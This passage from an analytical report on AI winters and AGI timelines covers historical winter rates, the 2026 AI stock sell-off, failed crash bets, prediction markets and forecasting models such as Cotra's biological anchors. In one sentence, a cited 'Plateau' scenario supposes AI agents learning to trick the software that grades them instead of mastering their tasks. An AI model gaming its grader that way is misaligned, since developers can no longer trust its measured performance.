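AI would save the least time on ideas that need long experience of the physical world, such as the world models LeCun wants for robots. More robots can collect data in parallel, and simulations can replace some of that data collection, but testing whether a machine runs reliably for a year takes a year. A learning method as different from today's as the one Byrnes expects might be just as hard for AI to find, because the literature that current models learned from is mostly about other methods. Existing benchmarks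 also might show no benefit until the new method was well developed.

If a stall began several years from now, the AI systems searching for the missing ideas would also be better than those of October 2026. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. Once the stall began, however, these systems would no longer improve quickly. If they still lacked research judgment, people would have to supply it.

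## How likely another winter is

AI has had one or two winters, periods when funding fell for years, since the field began in 1956, depending on how one counts. If winters keep starting at that rate, the chance of another starting within ten years is between one in five and one in three. But the record is so short that the true chance could be far higher or lower, and the details of the present boom therefore matter more than the historical average.

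### The historical rate

Suppose AI had winters from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. They cover 19 of the 70 years from 1956 to 2026, which leaves 51 in which a new winter could have started. Two did, a rate of 2/51, or 3.9% a year. If the rate λ is constant, the chance that at least one winter starts within *t* years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Over ten years, that is a 32% chance. But the American winter of the 1970s is doubtful. If the only real winter was the slump from 1987 to about 2010, then one winter began in 47 non-winter years, which is a chance of 2.1% a year, or 19% over ten years.

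One or two winters are too few to estimate their rate precisely. If winters start independently at a constant average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. At 14% a year, about seven winters would be expected to start in 51 years, and the chance of two or fewer would be 2.5%. At 0.5% a year, the chance of two or more would be 2.5%. If there were two winters, the 95% interval for the rate is therefore about 0.5% to 14% a year, which gives a 5% to 76% chance of at least one new winter over ten years. If there was only one, the interval is about 0.05% to 12% a year.

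Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are based on the assumption that every year outside a winter is equally risky. A winter can start only when there is plenty of funding to lose, so the risk is probably higher during a boom like the present one than in a quiet year such as 1960.

The rate also depends on how far funding has to fall, and for how long, to count as a winter. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. By its figures, corporate AI investment fell 49% from 2014 to 2015, in the middle of the deep learning boom, and hardly anyone remembers that as a winter. A useful definition has to require that funding stays low for several years.

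### The present boom and the boom of the 1980s

The present boom is far larger than the last one. Senator puts commercial investment in AI at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment at more than $252 billion in 2024, a rise of over 80-fold after inflation. The figures aren't fully comparable, since the later one includes the purchase of whole companies, but no adjustment would close such a gap. The two booms also differ in kind:

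| Feature | Expert systems in the 1980s | Large language models now |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, and large companies building systems for their own use | A few very large technology companies, their lenders and their customers |
| Who uses the systems | Mostly staff of large organisations | The general public, and staff in 78% of organisations |
| Special hardware | Lisp machines, made in small numbers and bought mainly by research laboratories | Chips made in huge numbers by some of the world's richest companies |
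| Typical weakness | Fails outside the cases its rules cover | Makes mistakes on the hardest tasks it can attempt |
| Upkeep | Engineers edit each customer's rules by hand | The developer trains a new model for all its customers at once |

Revenue is the best reason to expect a different outcome this time. OpenAI alone had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, while none of the four best-known companies specialising in expert systems still exists. Senator explains that they sold software without the knowledge it needed, and collecting that knowledge was the main cost. A language model already has broad knowledge when customers get it.

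Expert systems also disappointed customers because they often did only a small part of a professional's job. Senator points out that a program that diagnosed diseases didn't help doctors much, because diagnosis takes up little of their time. Language models may have a similar problem. Senator cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. But the leading AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, so customers must have been finding uses for AI outside those pilots.

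Reliability is harder to compare. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step job without a mistake only 82% of the time. But *The prospect of an AI winter* argues that people judge AI by its newest abilities, which are always its least reliable. GPT-3 failed all 50 attempts to sort a list of ten single-digit numbers, even when given 32 examples. About two years later, ChatGPT succeeded in all five of its attempts. Expert systems, which relied on hand-written rules, improved much more slowly.

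Driverless cars show what can happen when a technology stays unreliable for longer than its promoters promised. Companies in the field still raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the average for the previous decade, and the post concludes that there was no winter for driverless cars. But after years of disappointment, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. Other companies kept improving the technology and now run driverless taxis.

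The size of the present boom also makes it more fragile in one way, because no government is likely to replace hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment if investors withdrew it. When DARPA cut its basic AI research in 1988, by contrast, civilian agencies could make up the difference.

Research has also become concentrated on language models. Senator counted 264 papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title at the 2025 AAAI conference, up from 72 in 2024 and two in 2023. The 1983 conference, which was much smaller, had 19 papers in its expert systems category. If sponsors lost faith in language models, a lot of research would lose its main justification at once.

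### How booms end

Senator distinguishes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", customers and sponsors discover that the technology can't do what they expected and abandon it, as they did with expert systems. In "realism", the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for and build it into larger systems. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. Senator thinks a slow deflation is far more likely than either AGI through scaling or a disaster that leads to harsh regulation and a loss of funding.

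Disillusionment depends on what customers expect of AI as well as what it can do. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Thomas Haigh argues that calling language models "artificial intelligence" leads customers to believe the models have abilities they lack. If he is right, models could keep improving and still disappoint customers. But customers today can try a model for a few dollars before committing to it, whereas a company in 1985 had to hire specialists and build an expert system to find out whether it was useful.

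These endings can also follow one another. Senator's example of an explosion is the internet, which went through a severe crash first.

### Whether a financial crash would stall AI

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. In late October the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by large technology companies, briefly entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent high (Ehsan, *The Nasdaq 100 Briefly Fell Into a Correction*, 2026). Heavier losses came on 5 November, mainly among companies tied to data centres (AP, *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD 15%. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in building could put at risk around 30%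 of the US capacity due in 2028.

Others had warned of a crash for months. Economists at the European Central Bank did so in August, according to *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026). In October, the investor Ruchir Sharma explained in Foreign Affairs how a crash could happen, according to a summary by 虎嗅网. Technology companies invest in AI companies, which spend the money on the investors' own services, so revenue looks healthier than it is. Off-balance-sheet commitments such as leases will add about $3 trillion of hidden debt over the next decade. Sharma thinks rising long-term interest rates could end the boom by making this borrowing too expensive.

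A crash of this kind could start without the technology failing. The investor David Cahn thinks one has already begun. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026), he wrote on 30 November that the fall in share prices was probably just beginning, even though AI was improving quickly, for example at designing chips and circuit boards. Cahn invests in young AI companies, so he has a reason to praise the technology, but his warning about their finances runs against his interest.

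Use of a technology can keep growing after share prices collapse, as it did in the dot-com bust. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to regain its peak. The number of internet users still rose from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Many internet companies went bankrupt, but the survivors could hire their former staff and use the cables that failed telecoms companies had laid.

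AI is more exposed to a downturn than the internet was. Optical fibre lasts for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years. More people could get online without a new, much more expensive network every year, whereas recent progress in AI has depended on fast-growing computing power. Cahn adds that AI start-ups have less room to cut costs than the software companies that survived the downturn of 2021–22. Those companies could lay off staff and live on subscription revenue. Many AI companies have few staff and spend nearly all their money on chips, so they must raise more money or fail.

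The largest technology companies would survive, but they might not keep spending on AI. On 14 September, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors were separating companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it. Each company spends partly because its rivals do, so if one cut back, the others would have less reason to keep building.

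If spending on AI chips suddenly halved and stayed there, a rough calculation suggests that the total computing power in use would still grow by about 40% in each of the next two years. The computing power of the chips sold each year has been growing about 2.5-fold annually, which makes the total in use about 1.7 times the latest year's sales. A dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, so after the cut, next year's sales would be 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 times this year's. That would raise the total from 1.7 to 2.4 times this year's sales. The calculation ignores old chips that wear out, so the true growth would be somewhat lower.

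A 50% fall in investment would count as a winter by the definition in *The prospect of an AI winter*. Computing power would still grow, but at 40% a year instead of 150%, and AI would still improve, though probably much more slowly. After two such years, total computing power would be about 15 months behind the old trend. A short crash would therefore delay AGI by a year or two at most, unless researchers also left the field or governments restricted it. A winter as long as the one after 1987 would cause a much longer delay.

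### Warnings that have already failed

By March 2023, the commentator William Eden was predicting a new winter in a long thread on Twitter. *The prospect of an AI winter* sets out his three arguments:

- **AI isn't good enough.** It is too unreliable and too hard to inspect, and most valuable work needs to be right more than 99% of the time.
- **AI won't get much better.** The world will probably not get more than another hundredfold increase in computing power, which won't be enough for transformative AI without a new paradigm.
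- **AI won't be very profitable.** A ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a Google search, and a search business can't absorb such a difference.

The argument about profit has held up worst. In 2023 OpenAI expected revenue of $1 billion by 2024, and its revenue in 2025 was 13 times that. People turned out to want far more from AI than cheaper searches. But AI companies still spend more than they earn, so Eden could still be right that the business as a whole won't be profitable.

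His argument about limited computing power also looks weaker now. Emberson estimates that the world's AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, which means it rose more than a hundredfold in the four years to 2026, and it is still growing quickly. But Eden also said that a hundredfold increase would not be enough, and AGI has not arrived. He was half right about reliability. Models now complete long programming tasks that they could not attempt in 2023, but they still make mistakes that an employer would not accept from staff.

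The post put the chance of a winter by 2030 at only 5%, while historical rates implied 14% to 24% over those seven years. Its estimate was lower mainly because AI was already showing better results than in earlier booms, which has proved a good reason so far.

Two years later, the activist Remmelt Ellen made a bolder prediction. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* (Remmelt, 2025), he mentioned having guessed a 40% chance of an AI crash that year, though without exact criteria. On 8 May 2025 he and the trader Marcus Abramovitch published the terms of a bet. Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026, and Ellen would pay $5,000 if it didn't. The bet breaks even for both sides if the chance of a crash is about 17%. Ellen thought it was about 25%, and Abramovitch about 4%.

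Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, defined a crash as at least two of these three events:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Ellen had lost by early 2026. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post calculated that both AI companies had passed their thresholds for 2025 and, within two months, for 2026. Only Nvidia could still have missed its target.

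The bet measured revenue, so it would have missed the kind of crash Ellen thought most likely, in which investors withdrew their money but most customers kept their subscriptions. His broader forecast of a crash by 2029 is still open.

### The change of mood in 2025

Expectations can also fall without anyone losing money. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how forecasts of AGI moved closer early in 2025, when reasoning models appeared, and then moved away again. The forecasting site Metaculus collects predictions on the question "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" At the start of 2025, its forecast was July 2031. A year later it was November 2033, so the expected wait had grown from six and a half years to almost eight. The question's definition of AGI differs from this report's because it includes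 a physical test, assembling a model car.

Wiblin gives several technical reasons for the change. Models trained to reason about mathematics and code did not become equally good at messier tasks such as organising an event, though many people had hoped they would. More than two thirds of reasoning models' gains seemed to come from longer thinking, which raises the cost of every answer. Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining. If so, developers could not afford another increase as large as the last one, and progress in 2026 would be slower.

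The pessimistic argument was wrong. AI had nearly solved FrontierMath's hardest tier by September 2026, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Wiblin had said in January 2026 that he was not confident in the argument, because developers had always found something new to scale up when an earlier method gave smaller returns.

When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, scores on Epoch AI's capability index had been rising twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in the middle of the faster trend. This already contradicted a harsher view spreading among journalists and academics, that the disappointing launch showed progress had more or less stopped. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30 billion by the end of 2025, when even forecasters who were optimistic about AI had expected $16 billion.

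These failures discredit particular arguments, but they are weak evidence that a winter isn't coming. Even with a 3.9% chance of a winter starting each year, there was an 85% chance that none would start in the four years from 2023 to 2026. The warnings at the 1984 AAAI panel also looked wrong for three years before funding began to collapse.

### Current forecasts of a crash or slowdown

Most prediction market questions about an AI crash concern share prices. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Manifold gave a 25% chance of a yes to the question "AI bubble pops in 2026?". According to Mantic's *AI bubble pops in 2026*, the answer is yes if either of two falls occurs over three consecutive months of the year. One is a sustained fall of at least 20% from peak in the value of seven large technology companies, including Apple and Tesla. The other is a fall of at least 15% in the Nasdaq-100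 that major financial media attribute to an AI bubble bursting.

A similar question on Polymarket, where people bet real money, stood at 22% in late July, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. The question, "AI bubble burst in 2026?", had drawn only about $2,500 in trades, so one person with a few hundred dollars could have moved the price. Neither question measures whether funding stays low or AI stops improving.

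Questions about investment are more useful. In June 2018 Anthony (2018), in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, asked Metaculus users to forecast an index for the end of 2021, before the present boom. A newer Metaculus question covers "total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies in the world". In late 2025 its 74 forecasters gave median estimates of $634 billion for 2025 and $1.89 trillion for 2032. These medians imply growth of about 17% a year, which is far slower than in the recent past but the opposite of a winter. However, they are compatible with a deep fall between the two dates, and they don't show how likely the forecasters thought one was.

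In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its AI panel gave a 28% chance to slow progress by 2030, a 23% chance to rapid progress, and about a 50% chance to a moderate scenario. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society.

Critics objected that these numbers are not probabilities of the scenarios. The survey asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario matched reality best. Every expert could predict that 28% of the panel would choose the slow scenario and about half the moderate one, and still be nearly certain that the moderate scenario would be chosen most often. A member of the institute agreed that the report should have made clear that the figures were about the best match, and promised to correct it.

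The survey also had no option for experts who expected AI to stay at its 2025 level. Even the slow scenario includes AI that can do some of the work of a software engineer, a research assistant or a travel agent, and that occasionally solves a difficult problem in a new way. The 28% therefore combines people who expected a stall with people who expected steady gains. Wording can matter a great deal in such surveys. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave full automation a 50% chance by 2047 when asked about tasks, and by 2116 when asked about occupations.

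Governments and research institutes have mostly written scenarios instead of giving probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues describe four for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They assign no probabilities, not even equal ones, because the evidence is too weak to dismiss any of the four and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. In the scenario where progress slows, AI in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. Leading systems had already reached that level in programming by 2026.

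*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, comes closest to describing a winter. In its "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. By late 2026, progress has levelled off and investors have lost interest in very large projects. In 2027 the leading company makes a last attempt with a training run five times larger than any before it. In one of the scenario's two endings, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares collapse and many start-ups close.

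The first part of this scenario has not happened, but the later part still could, a few years late. The centre calls the scenario's ending "a bright winter" because people keep using the AI they have and cheaper models spread widely. Investors start to return during 2028, about a year after the crash. That would be much quicker than the recovery after 1987, and more like the 2015 fall in AI investment than any past AI winter.

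## How forecasting models represent a stall

A forecasting model ties the arrival of AGI to some quantity that grows over time, such as years of research or computing power. A stall delays AGI in the model only if it slows that quantity's growth. Most well-known models allow for a shortage of money or chips, but few include the possibility that AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet, so forecasters usually account for that using their own judgement.

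### Counting failed attempts

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson presents a model that doesn't use information about how AI works. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much research has taken place and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

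He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for that chance. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). After the 64 years without AGI to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance over the next 16 years. But Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years.

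Davidson's general version lets the forecaster start from a more plausible figure. Write *q* for the chance that the first trial succeeds, and *v* for how firmly the forecaster holds that estimate (he calls *v* the number of "virtual successes"). After *n* failures,

P(next trial succeeds) = 1 / (1/*q* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *q* is 1/2 and *v* is 1. If *q* is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the chance to 1/200 when *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 when *v* is 10.

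Davidson chose a range for *q* of 1/1,000 to 1/100 a year, based on how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures had taken. With *q* at 1/300 and *v* at 1, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 370 after the 70 failures up to 2026. The chance of waiting more than *m* further years is then 369/(369 + *m*), which has the same form as Lindy's law and the same long tail. The formula has no term for a missing idea, so someone who thinks AGI needs one can only choose a smaller *q*.

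Calendar years keep passing during a winter, so a winter has no effect on this version. Davidson also counted trials in two other ways. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done. In the other, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. If the relevant quantity multiplies by *G* in a year, that year contains

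ln *G* / ln 1.01

trials. When the chance per trial is small, the yearly chance of AGI is roughly proportional to this number.

Suppose the total amount of research has been growing by 20% a year, which gives 18 trials a year. If the number of researchers then halves, the total grows by only 8.3% the next year, which gives 8 trials, so the yearly chance of AGI falls by more than half. Even if the number of researchers stays constant, each year's work becomes a smaller share of the total, so the number of trials falls from about 15 in the first year to 6 in the tenth.

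Counting trials by computing power makes the model even more sensitive. If the computing power used for the largest system quadruples each year, there are 139 trials a year. If it grows 1.4-fold, there are 34. If nobody trains a larger system, there are none, and the model puts the yearly chance of AGI at zero. That is too low, because researchers could still find better methods using existing machines.

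Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting research and 15% counting computing power. The last two were higher because he expected research and computing power to grow quickly. For his overall estimate of 8%, he began with a weight of 30% on each of the three versions of his model and 10% on AGI being impossible. Only 60% of his starting weight was on the versions in which a winter makes a difference, which are those counting research and computing power.

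Davidson's method leaves out everything AI systems can now do, so it is a poor guide to the next few years. It is more useful as a check on very long timelines. He found that 64 years of failure to build AGI were not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. To put the probability of AGI by that year below about 5%, a forecaster would have had to believe in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

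### Counting insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, built a model in which progress towards AGI depends only on ideas. The group listed the major technical insights in the history of AI, meaning advances that make systems more capable without using more resources. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take.

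A simplified version assumes a steady rate of discovery. If researchers found a share *f* of the insights in the 70 years since 1956, they found *f*/70 a year, and the remaining 1 − *f* will take

70(1 − *f*)/*f* years

That is 17.5 years if *f* is 0.8, 70 years if *f* is 0.5, and less than four years if only one insight in twenty is missing.

In this model, if a winter halves the usual rate of research for ten years, researchers lose five years' worth of insights and AGI arrives five years later.

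Nobody knows *f*. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of waiting more than *t* years is 70/(70 + *t*), which is Lindy's law. The model therefore adds to Lindy's law only when the forecaster has a reason to think *f* is high or low. A list of past insights does not provide such a reason, because it contains no information about how many insights remain. Insights also vary greatly in importance. A model that counts the transformer and a minor refinement as one insight each could show steady progress during a period when nobody found anything important.

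### Missing ideas as a larger computing bill

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) became the best-known AI forecast of its time. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI), meaning one with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, and when somebody could afford it. As Epoch AI explains, the computation estimate is for the designs and algorithms of 2020, so the model starts by assuming that existing methods would work at a large enough scale.

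Her main hypotheses use this formula:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *KPᵅ*

*F* is the computation the system performs for each second of experience. *P* is its number of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. *KPᵅ*, in which *K* and *α* are constants, is the number of training examples a system of that size needs. *H* is the length of each example in seconds of experience. Cotra put *F* at about 10¹⁶ operations a second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and *P* at about 3 × 10¹⁴.

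She was least sure about *H*, which is 1 if a system can learn what it needs from one-second examples and about 30 million if it has to see how a plan turns out a year later. The median requirement therefore ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. Someone who thinks present methods learn too slowly from long experience could represent that view with a large *H*.

Cotra also used other anchors, such as the amount of computation in a human lifetime and in all of animal evolution. She gave her anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. A need for a new paradigm fits into that 10%. It can also fit into her treatment of algorithms. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she separates steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which would make an "astronomically large" or impossible training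 requirement feasible.

In this framework, a missing idea means that AGI requires far more computing power, and steady growth eventually meets any finite requirement. Suppose present methods needed 10¹⁵ times the effective computing power available today. Reaching that level would take 27 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, or under 15 at the 10.7-fold growth that Astral Codex Ten reports from Epoch AI's data. But if critics such as LeCun are right that language models can never reach AGI, no amount of growth would be enough.

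A reader's comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of the model, suggests how someone who thinks data is the bottleneck could adapt the model. They can put much of the probability on very high computing requirements, then make the requirement fall as fast as data collection improves. The same method works for a missing idea, except that the requirement would drop suddenly when somebody found it. The forecaster would still have to estimate the chance of finding the idea each year, and the anchors don't help with that estimate.

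The model's median date for transformative AI, in the 2050s, now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. The error did not come from how the model treated paradigms. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a related model that Davidson published in 2023, that model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

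Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model for using single fixed values for core quantities that ought to vary. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of early 2026. Fixed values also give too little probability to late dates, because if growth follows one smooth path, the simulations contain no decade in which growth halves.

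Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that a new paradigm could bring AGI sooner than Cotra expected. If scaling existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had 30 years to find something better. AGI has to wait for a new paradigm only if present methods would fail or take longer.

### A model built on trends in automation

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model forecasts when AI will fully automate coding, then when it will match the best people at choosing research directions, and then when it will do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts. The last milestone is slightly harder than AGI as defined here. The first version used the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective computing power would be needed to fully automate coding, and ran many simulations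 with different inputs.

In this model, computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly in later years. The AI Futures Project, in a reply to a reader, gives this as one reason for the forecast's long tail.

The model has no separate input for a missing idea. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its builders, thought continual learning and learning from little data were the two most plausible gaps in present methods. He raised the possibility of giving new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the trend, but left the question open. He also doubted that AI needs either ability to automate most AI research, and expected new paradigms to follow soon after that automation. If he is right, progress can speed up without people first finding the missing idea.

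In August 2026 the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple version in which uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that AI would fully automate coding when uplift reached 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. This would take 21 months, so AI would fully automate coding around May 2028. If each doubling took ten months, the date would be early 2030.

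The full model's assumption about how much coding AI could eventually do matters much more for a stall. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The model's builders put the top of the curve above 100% because they think it is unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important coding tasks. Someone who thinks present methods lack something fundamental would put the top lower. If those methods could never do more than 90% of the work, people would still need a tenth of the original time for the rest, so uplift could never exceed 10, even if AI did its share instantly. The model would then produce no date for full automation until a new paradigm raised the top of the curve.

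The models' builders adjust the results to account for what the models omit. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and leaves out data shortages. He also moved his 90th percentile, the date by which he was 90% confident it would happen, from 2062 to 2085. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead thought the model's chance of nearly 90% by January 2035 was too high and reduced it to 80%, which roughly doubled the probability of a later date. Much of the tail in these forecasts therefore comes from judgement, while the rest comes from thousands of simulations.

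Evidence in 2026 moved the forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect that AI will be able to replace every human AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that it will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

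These forecasts apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so they leave out a stall caused by government restrictions. Lifland and colleagues also obtained some of their results by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. This is a reasonable way to update, but it can't make a ceiling on what present methods can do more likely if none of the simulations includes one.

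### When AGI needs several breakthroughs

A model that does include missing ideas has to specify how many. Suppose breakthroughs come at random at an average rate of λ a year, and researchers have to make them one after another. The chance that *k* breakthroughs take more than *t* years is the chance that fewer than *k* have happened by then:

P(wait > *t*) = e^(−λ*t*) × [1 + λ*t* + (λ*t*)²/2! + … + (λ*t*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

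With an average of one breakthrough every nine years, λ is 1/9, and the results are:

| Breakthroughs AGI still needs | Chance within 10 years | Median wait | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 6 years | 21 years |
| 2 | 31% | 15 years | 35 years |
| 3 | 10% | 24 years | 48 years |

The median wait for one breakthrough is shorter than the nine-year average because a few very long waits pull the average up. Requiring three breakthroughs in a row instead of one quadruples the median but slightly more than doubles the 90th percentile, since three very long waits are unlikely to occur together. If separate groups could look for all three at the same time, each as fast as if it were the only search, the median wait would fall from 24 years to 14.

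Davidson tried a similar extension, in which researchers had to achieve several goals in sequence. This greatly reduced the chance of AGI in the first decades after 1956 but hardly changed his estimate for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many goals researchers had already achieved by 2020. A forecast depends on how many goals remain, which nobody can observe directly.

### An example that combines both possibilities

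Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that current methods are enough for AGI, in which case it arrives at a hazard rate of 15% a year. In the other 40% of cases, AGI requires one new paradigm. Researchers find its key idea at a rate of 5% a year and then take five years to develop it. The rates are continuous, so a rate of 15% means a 14% chance of AGI in the first year.

After *t* years, for any *t* of at least 5, the chance that AGI has not arrived is

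S(*t*) = 0.6e^(−0.15*t*) + 0.4e^(−0.05(*t*−5))

Before year 5 the second term is 0.4, because nobody has had time to develop a new paradigm. The median is 8.6 years, when the two terms are 0.165 and 0.334 and add up to a half. The chance that AGI has not arrived falls to 10% after 33.5 years. If present methods were certain to be enough, the median would be 4.6 years and the chance would fall to 10% after 15.4 years.

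Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 years | 33.5 years |
| Present methods produce AGI at 30% a year instead of 15% | 5.6 years | 32.7 years |
| Chance that AGI needs a new paradigm is 25% instead of 40% | 6.8 years | 26.4 years |
| Researchers find the idea at 20% a year instead of 5% | 6.7 years | 15.9 years |
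| Researchers find the idea at 2% a year | 9.8 years | 74.3 years |
| Development takes 10 years instead of 5 | 10.9 years | 38.1 years |

Doubling the speed of present methods brings the median forward by three years but hardly affects the 90th percentile. If present methods were enough, AGI would almost certainly have arrived by year 30, so nearly all the remaining probability is in futures that need a new paradigm. Cutting the discovery rate from 5% to 2% adds about a year to the median and 41 years to the 90th percentile. Two forecasters with nearly the same median could therefore disagree by decades about the 90th percentile.

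Uncertainty about the discovery rate also lengthens the tail. If the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, its average is still 5% and the median is still 8.6 years. But the 90th percentile rises from 33.5 to about 44 years, because the slow rate adds more years to the tail than the fast rate removes.

Yudkowsky's argument makes less difference. If researchers could also find a better paradigm in the futures where present methods would have been enough, AGI could arrive by either route, which would lower the median to 8.0 years and the 90th percentile to 32.9.

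The example also shows how much a forecaster should learn from ten years without AGI. The odds that AGI needs a new paradigm start at 40 to 60. The probability of ten years without AGI is e^(−0.25), or 0.78, if AGI needs a new paradigm and e^(−1.5), or 0.22, if it does not. The odds therefore rise by a factor of 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5, which raises the probability that a new paradigm is needed from 40% to 70%. The median further wait would then be almost ten years, longer than at the start.

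In practice, forecasters could update before the ten years had passed, because they would also see how AI systems were changing. If AI kept improving rapidly, and this was twice as likely when present methods are enough, the odds would fall from 2:3 to 1:3 and the probability from 40% to 25%. A clear plateau in the largest training runs would raise them. These likelihood ratios are hard to estimate.

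### Adding a funding winter

A winter can enter the example as a period when both rates fall. Suppose one starts in three years, halves both rates for six years and leaves development time unchanged. Researchers then do three years' worth of work in six, so dates well after the winter move back by three years. In general, if a winter lasts *w* years and cuts the rates to a fraction *r* of their normal level, the eventual delay is

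*w*(1 − *r*)

A severe winter that cut both rates by 80% for 13 years would cause a delay of 10.4 years. Thirteen years is roughly the length of the field's decline after 1987, but the 80% is invented. The table shows the effect of several kinds of winter, all starting in three years:

| Winter | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 years | 33.5 years |
| Both rates halve for 6 years | 11.0 years | 36.5 years |
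| Both rates fall by 80% for 13 years | 18.1 years | 43.9 years |
| A 25% chance of that severe winter | 9.9 years | 36.8 years |
| The severe winter, but only if AGI needs a new paradigm | 8.9 years | 43.3 years |

If a severe winter were certain to begin soon, the median time to AGI would more than double. But the historical record suggests only about a 20% to 30% chance of a winter starting within ten years, and a 25% chance of a severe one would add little more than a year to the median. Needing a new paradigm affects the tail of long timelines much more than a 25% chance of a severe winter does.

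The missing idea and the winter are probably connected, because investors are more likely to withdraw if present methods lack a necessary idea. The last row of the table assumes that the winter comes only in that case. This hardly changes the median but raises the 90th percentile by ten years, so a forecaster who treats the two risks as independent would underestimate the tail.

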